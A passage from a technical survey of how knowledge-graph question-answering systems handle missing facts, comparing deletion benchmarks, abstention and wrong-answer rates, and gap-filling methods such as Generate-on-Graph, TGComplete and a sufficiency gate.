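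These parsers use models that are tiny by current standards. Few results have been published for large language models on the same questions, and there seem to be none for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The best available evidence uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested in *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability*. GPT-4 wrote queries after the system was given only 100 labelled examples from the new question set, half of them unanswerable. The test had 250 answerable and 250 unanswerable questions from GrailQAbility.

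They started from an existing system that kept repairing its query until the query returned something. On an unanswerable question, that loop can end only in failure or a wrong answer. They first removed the loop and told GPT-4 that some questions have no valid query. This version scored 67.5 on the answerable questions and answered 19.6% of the unanswerable ones wrongly. However, it gave the right query or label for only 37.2% of the unanswerable questions.

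Their full system, FUn-FuSIC, restores the repairs but treats an empty result as a possible error instead of a certain one. It also translates each query back into plain English and has GPT-4 judge whether the translation matches the original question. If no query passes every check, the system takes a vote among the candidates and answers only if at least half agree. On GrailQAbility, these changes raised the share of correct queries and labels to 59.2% but left wrong answers (20.0%) and F1 on answerable questions (67.1) almost unchanged.

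Sawhney and colleagues also tested questions from another set, GraphQA, on the same damaged graph. Wrong answers did fall here, from 17.2% to 13.5%, and F1 on answerable questions rose slightly. In a smaller trial with 100 of these questions, they replaced the final vote with an ordinary vote that always takes the most common answer. Wrong answers rose from 10% to 36%, while F1 on answerable questions improved from 57 to 63. These are single runs on small samples, so a difference of a few points means little.

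RetinaQA wrongly answered fewer of the unanswerable questions in the same GrailQAbility test (15.2%), but its F1 on answerable questions was only 28.7. It had been trained on a different question set and adapted poorly to this one. GPT-4 had the advantage of writing useful queries after seeing very few examples, but it was no better at detecting unanswerable questions.

An empty result is also weaker evidence of a missing fact in a working system than in GrailQAbility, where the "no answer" label comes from a query known to be correct. A working system has only its own query, which may be wrong. *SAGA* (2026) describes a method that helps a language model choose relations that fit the schema. On one set of Wikidata questions, it cut empty results from 75.5% to 27.0%, so most of the original empty results must have come from bad queries. But in Sawhney and colleagues' manual check, treating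 an empty result as a sign of a faulty query was correct only 67.8% of the time.

None of these experiments has a language model read retrieved triples and write the answer, as in graph RAG. *KG-Guard* (2026) provides some evidence on that case, although it did not involve deliberate deletion. When the correct answer was absent from the retrieved subgraph, its language model abstained on 35% to 57% of the questions, depending on the dataset, and answered the rest. The adapted parsers answered unanswerable questions far less often, but the rates are not directly comparable because the questions differ and the parsers learned from thousands of unanswerable examples.

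### Cues left by the deletions

A system can score well on GrailQAbility without detecting that anything is missing from the graph. Deleting a relation affects every question that uses it, and those questions appear in both the training and the test data. A parser can then learn, for example, that questions about currencies have no answer. RetinaQA answered 3.0% of the unanswerable questions wrongly when all their missing elements had also been missing in training, and 11.7% when at least one had not been. The higher figure better indicates how it would handle a new gap.

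Unfamiliarity is another cue that models use to judge a question unanswerable. After adaptation, TIARA's F1 on answerable questions fell by about 3 points when the question used only familiar types and relations, but by 11 points when it used new ones. It seems to have partly treated unfamiliar types and relations as if they were missing from the graph. The opposite mistake also occurs. Among zero-shot questions with missing schema elements, the adapted RnG-KBQA wrongly answered about 10% when everything in the question was unfamiliar, and 17% when the question also contained a type or relation familiar from answerable questions.

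Patidar and colleagues may have strengthened this cue by deleting rare types and relations more often, on the reasonable assumption that well-known ones are less likely to be missing from a real graph. An obscure topic therefore hints that the question is unanswerable. A simple check would be to train a classifier on the questions alone and see how many labels it gets right, but Patidar and colleagues don't report one.

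In GRACE, Pham and colleagues ask the same question with an intact graph and a damaged one, so the wording can't be used to predict whether the question is answerable. The graph itself can still reveal the deletion, so they added a training penalty to keep their sufficiency check from simply learning what a complete graph looks like.

### Real gaps are messier

Some real gaps look just like those made by deletion. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) examined failed queries on Wikidata and found that the entry for the book *Writers & Lovers* had no publisher, as if a fact had been deleted, and that Sevika, a character in the series *Arcane*, had no entry, as if an entity had been deleted.

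Other gaps have no counterpart in GrailQAbility. Wikidata recorded that John Prine had won a Grammy but didn't connect the award to the album *Fair & Square*. A system that retrieves the award could easily answer "yes" to a question about that album. In *iQUEST* (2025), a search for the school that publishes the *Harvard Review* found a node with an identification number but no name. In both cases the graph contains part of the fact, so the gap is probably harder to recognise than one left by a complete deletion.

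The proportions are artificial too. Patidar and colleagues made a third of the questions unanswerable, in line with earlier question sets of other kinds, and divided them almost evenly among the four kinds of deletion. Nobody knows the proportions in real graphs, which surely vary from one graph to another. ReTraCk and Pangu, which did worst on missing facts, would do poorly on a graph with a stable schema and many missing facts, while RetinaQA would do better.

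Deletion also produces only questions that a fuller graph could answer. Patidar and colleagues acknowledge that their set has no questions with false premises. *UAQFact* (2025) includes some, such as "Who is the sibling of Nero Caesar and also the father of Seti I?", which no addition to the graph would make answerable.

### When the answer survives the deletion

An "unanswerable" label can be wrong because the graph still supports an answer by another route. Patidar and colleagues tracked every path that the recorded query could follow, but a question may have more than one reasonable query. For example, the triple for France's currency might be deleted while the graph still lists France as a member of the eurozone and the euro as the eurozone's currency. The graph would then still support the answer "euro", but the benchmark would count it as wrong.

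Sawhney and colleagues found such cases among their system's errors on the GraphQA questions. Some ambiguous questions had two valid queries in the full graph. The deletion had removed only the one on record, so the system lost credit for using the other. They didn't count these cases separately, but the cases belong to a group of errors that made up 8.4% of the test questions, so their share is smaller than that.

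Patidar and colleagues also report a lenient score that accepts the answer from the original graph. On unanswerable questions, the adapted TIARA's lenient score was only 2 points higher than its strict score. Some of that difference comes from accidental overlap, as with the 152 football leagues, which included one of the seven original answers. Mislabelled questions therefore can't change the overall results for these parsers much.

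They may matter more for a language model that reads the triples directly, because it can combine facts in ways that no recorded query covers. Such a model can also answer using facts learned in training. *iQUEST* reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 18.5 on GrailQA and 46.5 on WebQSP, an older set of real user questions, without a graph. Larger models probably retain more facts from training. GrailQA's lower score makes it the better starting point for deletion, although 18.5 is still high for such a small model.

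Whether a remembered answer should count as wrong depends on what the test is for. The strict score measures whether a system stays within its evidence, which a hospital or law firm would want to know. The lenient score also rewards a system for recovering the correct answer despite the deleted facts. Many researchers are interested mainly in recovery, so they delete facts but keep the original answer as the correct one. Researchers tested Generate-on-Graph this way, using random deletions, and *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to compare four types of deletion.

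## Experiments that remove facts but still expect an answer

When researchers delete facts but still count only the original answer as correct, a response of "insufficient information" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. This scoring is fair to a cautious system only if the remaining facts still support the original answer, and in several of these experiments they often don't.

### Which missing facts cost the most

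In MissDiag, Wang and colleagues gave 13 systems questions that each came with a small graph of supporting triples. They deleted up to 30% of the triples, always leaving at least one, and compared each system's score on the same question before and after. They chose the triples in four ways:

- **Random removal** picks triples by chance.
- **Source-context removal** takes triples that touch an entity named in the question but do not touch the answer.
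- **Relation-level removal** deletes the triples of the most common relation in the small graph, then those of the next most common.
- **Answer-adjacent removal** takes triples that touch the answer or lie one hop from it, nearest first.

The main comparison uses 1,050 questions for which all four removals were possible. The table gives six of the systems' F1 on the intact graph and the change in points after each removal.

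| System | Intact F1 | Random | Source-context | Relation-level | Answer-adjacent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSM | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | +5.2 | −12.1 |
| NuTrea | 77.2 | −1.9 | +9.9 | +2.7 | −12.2 |
| KG-GPT | 45.7 | −7.0 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −10.3 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | −7.0 | −3.9 | −6.0 | −11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | −12.1 | −2.3 | −8.9 | −19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading the triples directly | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −7.4 | −21.3 |

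Removing facts near the answer hurt all 13 systems the most, lowering their scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. The four language models that read the triples directly lost an average of 26.7 points on the smallest graphs and 7.4 on the largest, which probably contain more alternative routes to the answer. Losses were also about twice as large on questions with several answers as on those with one (30.2 points against 14.4). Strict marking doesn't explain the pattern, because accepting answers with the same meaning changed these losses by less than one point.

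Some systems improved when facts near the question's entities were removed. NSM and NuTrea, neural networks trained to search graphs, gained 24.1 and 9.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the removed facts had been distractors.

A system's score may drop only slightly after source-context removal even if the system handled the gap poorly. For the Paris question, this removal would delete (Paris, capital of, France) and leave (France, currency, euro). Nothing in the remaining text connects Paris to the euro, so the evidence is insufficient. But a model can still get full marks by choosing the only currency in the text.

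Qwen2.5-7B still scored 64.0 after the facts nearest the answer were deleted from the graph. It may have used the remaining triples or what it learned in training. A run without a graph would have helped to separate these two sources, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

### Deleting a fact that other facts imply

In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to random deletion because a lower score could mean either that a system reasons badly or that the question no longer has an answer in the graph. For their benchmark, BRINK, they deleted a fact only if other facts in the graph implied it.

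A program first looks for rules in the graph. One might be that if X has a parent Y, and Y has a child Z, then X and Z are siblings. The program measures how reliable each rule is:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\text{cases where the graph contains both the conditions and the conclusion}}{\text{cases where the graph contains the conditions}}$$

For each rule that passes, Zhou and colleagues take up to 30 cases, delete the conclusion and keep the conditions. GPT-4 then writes a question about the deleted fact. For example, a system can no longer look up that two people are siblings, but it can still infer this from their shared parent.

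However, the confidence threshold is only 0.3, so a rule can pass even if the graph contains its conclusion in just three out of ten cases where its conditions hold. Some of the missing conclusions may also be true, but the rule still makes its conclusion likely at best. In one BRINK question, a system has to work out which series the Lumia 610 phone belongs to. The remaining evidence is that the Lumia 620 is linked to it as a neighbouring model and belongs to the Nokia Rise series. Nokia Rise is a reasonable guess, but neighbouring models can belong to different series. A cautious system could fairly abstain, but it would lose the point.

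Zhou and colleagues tested six systems on three graphs, and in most cases scores fell noticeably after the direct fact was removed. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) reports that StructGPT's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.40 on the part of BRINK that uses Wikidata. RoG and GNN-RAG, two systems trained on graph questions, started just below 0.8 and fell to between 0.62 and 0.68. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such systems had learned to use indirect paths by training on incomplete graphs.

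To test whether models rely on memory, Zhou and colleagues replaced entity names with random numbers, so that "Barack Obama" became "39". Scores were clearly higher with real names. Freebase's official identifiers, which might have appeared in the models' training data, worked no better than random numbers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memorised knowledge.

Memory is probably part of the explanation, but names also make the evidence easier to understand. A model can recognize "United States Dollar" as a currency but can't tell what "1109" refers to. Names also raised scores on the complete graph, where the needed fact was available. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from remembered answers.

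The published examples include some plain errors. When asked who Ian Holm's spouse was, one system answered "Marriage", even though it had retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton as the spouse. It had also retrieved unrelated triples about types of union. Another system, when asked which country Calvados is in, retrieved only that Calvados belongs to Lower Normandy and contains Caen, and answered "Spain".

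The graph still contained (France, contains, Calvados), so a wider search could have fixed this. *GR-Agent* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to make that search. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the tests, can list chains of relations leading from the question's entity, fill those chains with actual entities, or write the answer, but it has no action for abstaining. If one hop turns up too little, it can extend the search to three hops.

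GR-Agent answered the Calvados question correctly and did better than the other untrained systems. When it gave at least one correct answer to a question, it included the deleted answer 63.6% of the time if the rule reversed a relation such as "spouse", and 43.5% of the time if one relation implied a broader one. These percentages exclude questions it got entirely wrong, so they don't measure how often it guessed.

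*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its prompt includes a warning that the direct relation may be missing and an instruction to infer the answer from other paths. This instruction suits BRINK, where another path exists, but when there is no such path, it could encourage the model to build an answer from loosely related facts.

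### Letting the model supply the fact

A system can also write the missing triple itself, as *Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed. The paper also introduced a benchmark that many later studies use. Xu, He and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from WebQSP and 1,000 from CWQ, whose questions are more complex. For each question, they randomly deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the "crucial" triples, meaning those on the recorded path to the answer. When they deleted a triple, they also deleted every other relation between its two entities.

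Their system, Generate-on-Graph, alternates between three steps. One of their examples asks for the time zone of Apple's headquarters:

1. **Think.** The language model decides what it needs next, here the location of the headquarters.
2. **Search.** It looks up Apple in the graph and finds Cupertino. It then looks for Cupertino's time zone, but that triple is missing.
3. **Generate.** The system selects related triples, such as (Cupertino, located in, California). From these and its memory, the model writes several candidate triples and keeps those it considers most likely to be true, including (Cupertino, time zone, Pacific Standard Time).

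Xu and colleagues compared this with Think-on-Graph, in which a language model walks through the graph one relation at a time but does not write new triples. These are the percentages of CWQ questions answered correctly with GPT-3.5:

| Crucial triples deleted | Think-on-Graph | Generate-on-Graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.2 | 55.7 |
| 20% | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| 40% | 37.9 | 44.3 |
| 60% | 33.7 | 36.2 |
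| 80% | 31.4 | 34.4 |

Without any graph, GPT-3.5 scored 38.8 on CWQ when told to reason step by step, so Think-on-Graph with 40% of the crucial triples deleted did slightly worse than no graph. The gap of 0.9 points is only about nine questions. The WebQSP result is unclear because two tables in the paper give Think-on-Graph different scores, 63.4 and 61.4, and the no-graph score of 62.2 falls between them. A badly damaged graph can evidently be worse than no graph. At 80% deletion, the CWQ gap is much larger and Generate-on-Graph also falls below the no-graph score, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

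Part of Think-on-Graph's loss may come from abstentions, which the benchmark counts as failures. After the triple placing the Appalachian Mountains in North America was deleted, Think-on-Graph found no useful path and replied that it needed more information. That reply is sensible for a system meant to stay within its evidence. Generate-on-Graph found three mountains in the range, wrote a triple placing the range in North America, and was marked correct.

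Generate-on-Graph can also output "unknown", but the system then goes back and searches one hop further, which helps if the graph contains more evidence. Xu and colleagues don't report how many questions still ended in "unknown", and their error analysis puts "unknown" in the same category as naming the wrong entity.

With Qwen-1.5-72B and 40% deletion, turning off the step that writes triples lowered accuracy on CWQ only from 50.6% to 48.6%, so most of the advantage over Think-on-Graph must have come from better searching. With GPT-3.5 and the same deletion level, the system wrote triples for 35.9% of CWQ questions and got 52.9% of those right. These questions may be harder than average, but an operator would still see many wrong answers based on invented evidence.

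The system's own check offers limited protection because the model checks the triples it generates against its memory, which may also be their source. When asked for Syracuse University's mascot, it generated and accepted "Orangemen", a name for the teams, instead of Otto the Orange. Later steps treat accepted triples like this one the same as facts from the graph.

### Choosing from candidates, and trying stronger models

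El Khatib and Difallah tried to make the filled-in facts depend less on the model's memory. Their system, Explore-over-Graph, uses patterns in the remaining graph to list candidates, and the language model chooses among them.

If France has no "currency" relation, for example, the system first considers what kind of entity France is. It scores each relation *r* by how often it occurs with entities of the same type *t*:

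$$\psi(r\mid t)=\frac{\text{times } r \text{ occurs with entities of type } t}{\text{times any relation occurs with entities of type } t}$$

Since many other countries have a currency, the system can suggest this relation for France. A second component, trained on the damaged graph, then ranks possible values. It represents entities and relations as vectors and estimates how plausible each triple would be. The language model might receive the euro, the Swiss franc and the pound as candidates and choose one.

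The first step, finding the right relation, works well with suggestions based on type. When the system considered only relations attached to the question's entity, it found the right first relation for 80.2% of WebQSP questions on the full graph, but for 35.0% with 40% of crucial triples deleted and 10.5% with 80% deleted. With suggestions based on type, it found the relation for about 77% to 78% at each of these levels. Finding the right value is harder. The correct entity ranked second on average with the full graph, 15th with 40% deletion and 51st with 80%.

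A model can still answer from memory. If it can recall France's currency, it will pick the euro from almost any list containing it. The list excludes values not drawn from the graph, but it isn't evidence that the chosen value is correct.

El Khatib and Difallah tested the system with six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with the full graph, with 40% of crucial triples deleted, and with the model alone.

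| Model | WebQSP: full | 40% deleted | No graph | CWQ: full | 40% deleted | No graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.9 | 71.8 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 61.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 83.5 | 76.4 | 72.0 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
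| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 62.8 |

Every model lost accuracy when facts went missing, so El Khatib and Difallah conclude that a stronger model alone does not solve the problem. The results support this, since Claude Opus 4.8 lost 8.8 points on CWQ, about as many as GPT-3.5. Think-on-Graph shows the same weakness on WebQSP with 40% deletion, where it scored 78.6 with either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, slightly below what each model scored alone.

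They also argue that Explore-over-Graph's gains do not come mainly from memory, since the models did much worse without a graph, but this was true of only some models. Without a graph, GPT-5.5 answered 74.0% of CWQ questions correctly, and adding the damaged graph raised this by only 1.9 points. The gain for GPT-3.5 was 1.6 points on both question sets. As models memorize more of Freebase, these public questions become less useful for testing what a system does when it really lacks a fact.

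The no-graph scores also vary a lot between papers. El Khatib and Difallah report 76.0 and 54.1 for GPT-3.5, while Xu and colleagues report 62.2 and 38.8 for step-by-step reasoning with GPT-3.5 on the same two question sets. Compared with the higher scores, even Generate-on-Graph with 40% deletion would score more than 9 points lower than using no graph. The prompts, model versions or marking may differ, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

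Explore-over-Graph's error analysis is more informative about missing evidence. With GPT-3.5 and 40% deletion, the correct answer was absent from the retrieved paths in 89.7% of the system's failures on WebQSP and 89.3% on CWQ. Given the system's accuracy, these cases make up about 20% of all WebQSP questions and 40% of all CWQ questions. Abstaining would have been a good response to most of them, but the analysis doesn't separate abstentions from wrong answers.

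### Checking a new fact against a text

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, sought a compromise between filling every gap and filling none. Their system, TGComplete, adds a missing triple only if it finds supporting text.

When the search reaches a gap, TGComplete retrieves passages, mostly from Wikipedia, and extracts a candidate value. A language model then judges whether the passages support the new triple. This verdict is worth 1 for yes, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for no. The system also gives a score between 0 and 1 for the number of different articles that mention both entities together, and combines the two:

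$$\text{score}=0.65\times\text{verdict}+0.35\times\text{agreement between articles}$$

The system accepts the triple if it scores at least 0.5 and doesn't contradict the graph, for example by giving a person a second date of birth. A clear "yes" scores 0.65, which is enough to meet the threshold on its own. "Uncertain" scores 0.39, so it also needs some agreement between articles, and a "no" can never pass. If the triple fails, the system searches again up to twice at the same threshold. If nothing passes, it leaves the gap open.

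Kang and colleagues used the deletion benchmark from Generate-on-Graph, where the missing facts are known, to check whether textual support shows that a triple is correct. They ran 300 questions in each of four settings with Qwen2.5-7B. Between 76% and 96% of the correct triples had no supporting passage, even after a search through all 6,040 articles in the collection. Many Freebase facts aren't stated in any single passage. A search that combined several passages or used tables might find support for more of them.

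Requiring support therefore means rejecting many true facts. With 40% deletion, 24.4% of the triples that TGComplete rejected on CWQ were correct, as were 50.2% on WebQSP. The triples that it accepted matched a deleted fact more often than those that Generate-on-Graph wrote:

| | Generate-on-Graph, CWQ | TGComplete, CWQ | Generate-on-Graph, WebQSP | TGComplete, WebQSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
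| Triples accepted | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Accepted triples that match a deleted one | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

Even 21.4% is low, but only exact matches counted, so a true fact expressed with a slightly different relation was scored as a miss. The differences in answer accuracy are not statistically significant.

It isn't clear that the check explains why TGComplete's triples are better. An initial search found supporting passages for only 4% of the correct triples that Generate-on-Graph wrote for CWQ and 4% of the incorrect ones, so textual support did not distinguish them. TGComplete may do better largely because it takes its candidates from text, while Generate-on-Graph often takes them from memory.

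Rejecting triples hardly affected accuracy because few answers depended on them. With 40% deletion, between 95% and 97% of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers needed no unsupported triple. Often the answer was still reachable through the remaining graph. But about 30% of both systems' correct answers on CWQ were not reachable even with the new triples, and came directly from the language model.

TGComplete can thus leave a fact out of the graph and still answer the question. For example, it can leave out (France, currency, euro) for lack of a source and then answer "euro" from memory. Two people reviewed a sample of 120 answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they could verify only 6.7% of TGComplete's and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's. Recording the source of each accepted triple helps someone audit the graph, but here it did little to help people check answers.

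Memory helps much less with recent facts. Kang and colleagues also tried 200 questions that require up-to-date knowledge, such as facts from 2025. TGComplete answered 14.5% correctly and Generate-on-Graph 13.5%. These questions may be harder in other ways, but the low scores suggest that results on old Freebase questions overstate how well either system would fill gaps in a graph of new or private information.

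### Where the lost answers go

A fall in accuracy shows how many correct answers a system lost, but not what it said instead. With GPT-4, Think-on-Graph's accuracy on CWQ fell from 71.0% to 56.1% after Xu and colleagues deleted 40% of the crucial triples. Suppose that the system never abstained on the full graph, so that its other 29 replies in every 100 were wrong. The same fall is compatible with very different behaviour on the damaged graph:

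| What replaced the 15 lost answers | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only abstentions | 56 | 29 | 15 |
| Only wrong answers | 56 | 44 | 0 |

In the first case, the system detected the gaps and gave no more wrong answers than before. In the second, it gave 15 more without warning the reader. Accuracy is the same in both cases, and the real result could lie anywhere between them. A larger drop in accuracy isn't necessarily more dangerous either, since a system that abstains on 20 questions it used to answer correctly misleads fewer people than one that now answers 10 of them wrongly.

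Rankings have the same flaw. As with other tests scored only as right or wrong, they reward guessing. For example, a system with 56 correct answers and 44 abstentions would rank below one with 58 correct answers and 42 wrong ones.

A steady score doesn't prove the evidence was sufficient either, because the model may have recalled the answer. These experiments would be more useful if researchers reported wrong answers and abstentions separately and marked which questions the remaining facts still answer. Abstaining on a BRINK question is usually wrong, because another path leads to the answer. After random deletion, abstaining may be the best reply available, so researchers have to check what evidence is left before counting it as a mistake.

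## Experiments in which the right response is to abstain

The GRACE benchmark gives credit for abstaining when the graph lacks a needed fact and for answering when the graph supports an answer. Pham and colleagues paired each of its 4,028 questions with five versions of one graph. Because the questions are the same for every version, differences in accuracy between versions can't come from question difficulty.

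### One question, five graphs

The questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikidata with a formal query for each. Pham and colleagues ran the queries, recorded the path to each answer, and kept that path and its neighbouring facts as the intact graph. They then made four altered copies. This is what happens to "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?":

| Version | Change to the graph | Effect in the Paris example | Correct choice |
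| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | None | Paris → France → euro | Euro |
| Severed | Removes a triple on the path | (France, currency, euro) is missing | Insufficient information |
| Similar distractors | Adds entities of the same type as the answer | (France, former currency, French franc) appears beside the path | Euro |
| Hubs | Adds entities with very many links | Europe, the EU and their connections appear beside the path | Euro |
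| Swapped | Replaces the answer with another entity | (France, currency, French franc) | French franc |

All five versions come with the same four options in the same order: the true answer, the entity used in the swap, "Insufficient information to answer", and another wrong answer. Pham and colleagues started with 6,046 candidate questions and kept those for which all five versions passed their checks, which gave 20,140 question-graph pairs.

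They report accuracy on each version and the average of the five. The average is a poor measure of safety. A system that ignored the graph and remembered every true answer would answer every severed question wrongly but still average 60%, because the true answer is correct in three of the five versions. A system that always abstained would average 20%.

### Retrieval systems on severed and intact graphs

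Pham and colleagues ran four retrieval systems on these graphs and passed what each one retrieved to the same language model. RAPTOR organises material into a hierarchy of summaries. The FAICO-style retriever selects a connected set of triples. GraphRAG, here a specific program rather than the general method, groups related entities into communities. LightRAG searches a local part of the graph. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with failed runs and unreadable replies counted as wrong.

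| System | Usable replies | Intact | Severed | Similar distractors | Hubs | Swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPTOR | 99.68 | 62.16 | 52.58 | 56.28 | 55.88 | 40.47 |
| FAICO-style | 100.00 | 31.33 | 69.86 | 31.63 | 31.26 | 19.71 |
| GraphRAG | 29.98 | 13.95 | 16.26 | 12.41 | 15.39 | 10.13 |
| LightRAG | 90.29 | 49.29 | 44.30 | 45.08 | 48.37 | 36.35 |

The FAICO-style retriever has the best score on severed graphs, with wrong answers to about 30% of the questions against 47% for RAPTOR. But it chose the right answer on only 31.33% of intact graphs. The other 68.67% must be abstentions or wrong answers, and the published scores don't separate the two. If they were all abstentions, the system abstained almost as often when the path was complete (68.67%) as when it was broken (69.86%). If some were wrong answers, the system made those mistakes even though the graph contained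 all the evidence it needed.

RAPTOR answered 62.16% of questions correctly on intact graphs, so it abstained on at most 37.84% of them. It abstained on 52.58% of questions with severed graphs, a rate at least 14.7 points higher. For the FAICO-style retriever, the minimum difference is only 1.2 points. That retriever would give more correct responses than RAPTOR only if at least 64% of the questions had severed graphs, and few people would deploy a system on a graph that incomplete.

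The GraphRAG and LightRAG results can't support a ranking. GraphRAG produced a usable reply in only 30% of cases, so its scores mostly reflect failed runs. About 45% of its usable replies were correct, but those cases may have been easier or harder than the rest. The LightRAG run covers 2,946 of the 4,028 questions, and about a tenth of its replies were unusable.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) reports an even more lopsided case. A system that read only triples handled 98.67% of unanswerable questions correctly, but 22.55% of comparison questions and 18.70% of questions about time. A system based on summaries of the whole graph showed the opposite pattern, scoring 19.27% on unanswerable questions, 64.02% on comparison questions and 53.34% on questions about time. A third system, which searched the area around the question's entities, scored 80.07%, 60.63% and 50.60% respectively. The third system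 is the obvious choice for most uses, although it did not score highest on any of the three kinds of question.

### Deciding before looking at the graph

Some systems avoid unnecessary retrieval by first predicting whether the language model needs it. Pham and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict from the question alone whether the model could answer without a graph.

The first classifier skipped retrieval for about 12% of questions and raised average accuracy from 55.41% to 56.81%. The second skipped it for 68% and lowered the average to 53.09%. Most of that loss came from the swapped graphs, where accuracy fell from 42.38% to 32.72% because the model often answered without the fact that should have overridden its memory.

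Accuracy on severed graphs barely changed with either classifier. However, a model that skips retrieval gives the same reply to all five versions of a question, so it can't be right on both the intact and the severed graph. If it abstains, the reason is low confidence in what it learned in training, not the missing triple. A question-only classifier may be a sensible way to save money, but it can't detect missing evidence because it doesn't take that evidence as input.

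### Marking relevant facts made abstention worse

The main experiment in GRACE tests whether telling a model which facts matter improves its performance. Pham and colleagues built a small network, QCFSE, that takes the question and all the triples as input and passes information between triples that share an entity. It scores each triple's importance, then adds the scores and the connections between triples to the list as notes.

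The language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, received the same triples in the same order with and without the notes. Its own weights didn't change either, so any difference in accuracy comes from the notes. QCFSE-SA adds a separate check for sufficiency. These are the percentages correct on three of the five versions:

| System | Intact | Severed | Similar distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain list of triples | 62.76 | 55.41 | 62.14 |
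| With relevance notes (QCFSE) | 69.02 | 47.39 | 66.63 |
| With notes and sufficiency check (QCFSE-SA) | 69.02 | 67.85 | 60.10 |

The notes raised accuracy on all four versions in which the graph still supports an answer, with the largest gain (7.55 points) on swapped graphs. They lowered accuracy by 8 points on severed graphs.

Pham and colleagues explain this by the difference between relevance and sufficiency, and the Paris example makes the argument easy to follow:

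1. In the intact graph, the notes mark (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro) as important. The two triples together give the answer, so the notes help.
2. Severing the path removes the second triple. The first is as relevant to the question as before, so it can still get a high score. A triple about France's former currency may get one too.
3. Each relevance score describes one triple. None of them describes whether the triples add up to an answer, so the notes contain no warning about the gap.
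4. The language model now sees a few highlighted facts about Paris and French money, and it is more likely to choose a currency.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) builds on *Sufficient Context*, a 2025 study of text retrieval that counts context as sufficient if a diligent reader could answer the question from it alone. A reader given only the severed Paris graph could not answer the question, however relevant each line was.

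A simpler explanation also fits the scores. The notes might just make the model more willing to pick an entity over "Insufficient information". That would raise accuracy wherever an entity is correct and lower it on severed graphs, even if the model ignored which triples the notes marked. Attaching the same notes with shuffled scores would help distinguish these explanations, but Pham and colleagues don't report such a test. Under either explanation, helping a model use its evidence made it worse at noticing that evidence was missing.

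Whether the notes are worth using on their own depends on how often the graph has gaps. If every graph were either intact or severed, the notes would raise the share of correct responses as long as fewer than about 44% of the graphs were severed. However, they would still increase wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 45% to 53%.

### A separate check for sufficiency

QCFSE-SA adds a gate in front of the language model. The network combines all the triples into one summary, compares it with the question, and produces a support score *c* between 0 and 1. If *c* is below a threshold τ, the system chooses "Insufficient information" without consulting the language model:

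$$\text{response}=\begin{cases}\text{insufficient information} & \text{if } c<\tau\\ \text{the language model's choice} & \text{if } c\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

The network learned this score from pairs of graphs for 4,250 other questions, one intact (*C*) and one severed (*B*). The main part of the training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the questions, where γ is the support score before the network converts it to the 0-to-1 scale:

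$$\log\left(1+e^{\,m-\gamma(q,C)+\gamma(q,B)}\right)$$

This loss is small when the intact graph outscores the severed one by well over the margin *m*, and it grows as that gap shrinks or reverses. Training therefore pushes the two scores for each question apart.

On validation questions, the network ranked every intact graph above its severed partner. However, ranking each pair correctly doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work for all of them. Suppose one question's graphs score 0.9 when intact and 0.6 when severed, and another's score 0.5 and 0.2. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but a threshold high enough to reject the first severed graph would also reject the second intact one.

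Pham and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best average accuracy over the five versions of 300 further questions, then fixed it before the final test. The gate raised accuracy on severed graphs from 47.39% to 67.85%, 12.44 points above the plain system. Average accuracy over all five versions was 62.78% with the gate and 57.17% for the plain system (the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 5.04 to 6.17 points).

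Abstaining is always wrong on intact graphs, so the gate can lower accuracy there but not raise it. Accuracy was 69.02% with and without the gate, so it withheld no correct answers. On graphs with similar distractors, it withheld correct answers to 6.5% of the questions. This loss outweighed the benefit of the notes and left accuracy 2.04 points below that of the plain system.

That difference is odd, because adding triples to a graph can't break an existing path. A check for a complete path should give the same result on the intact graph and on the one with distractors, so this gate must have responded to something else. It was not trained on graphs with added distractors, and its summary is a weighted average in which the weights of all the triples add up to 1. Several extra currencies could therefore have diluted the triples that supported the answer, although nobody has tested this.

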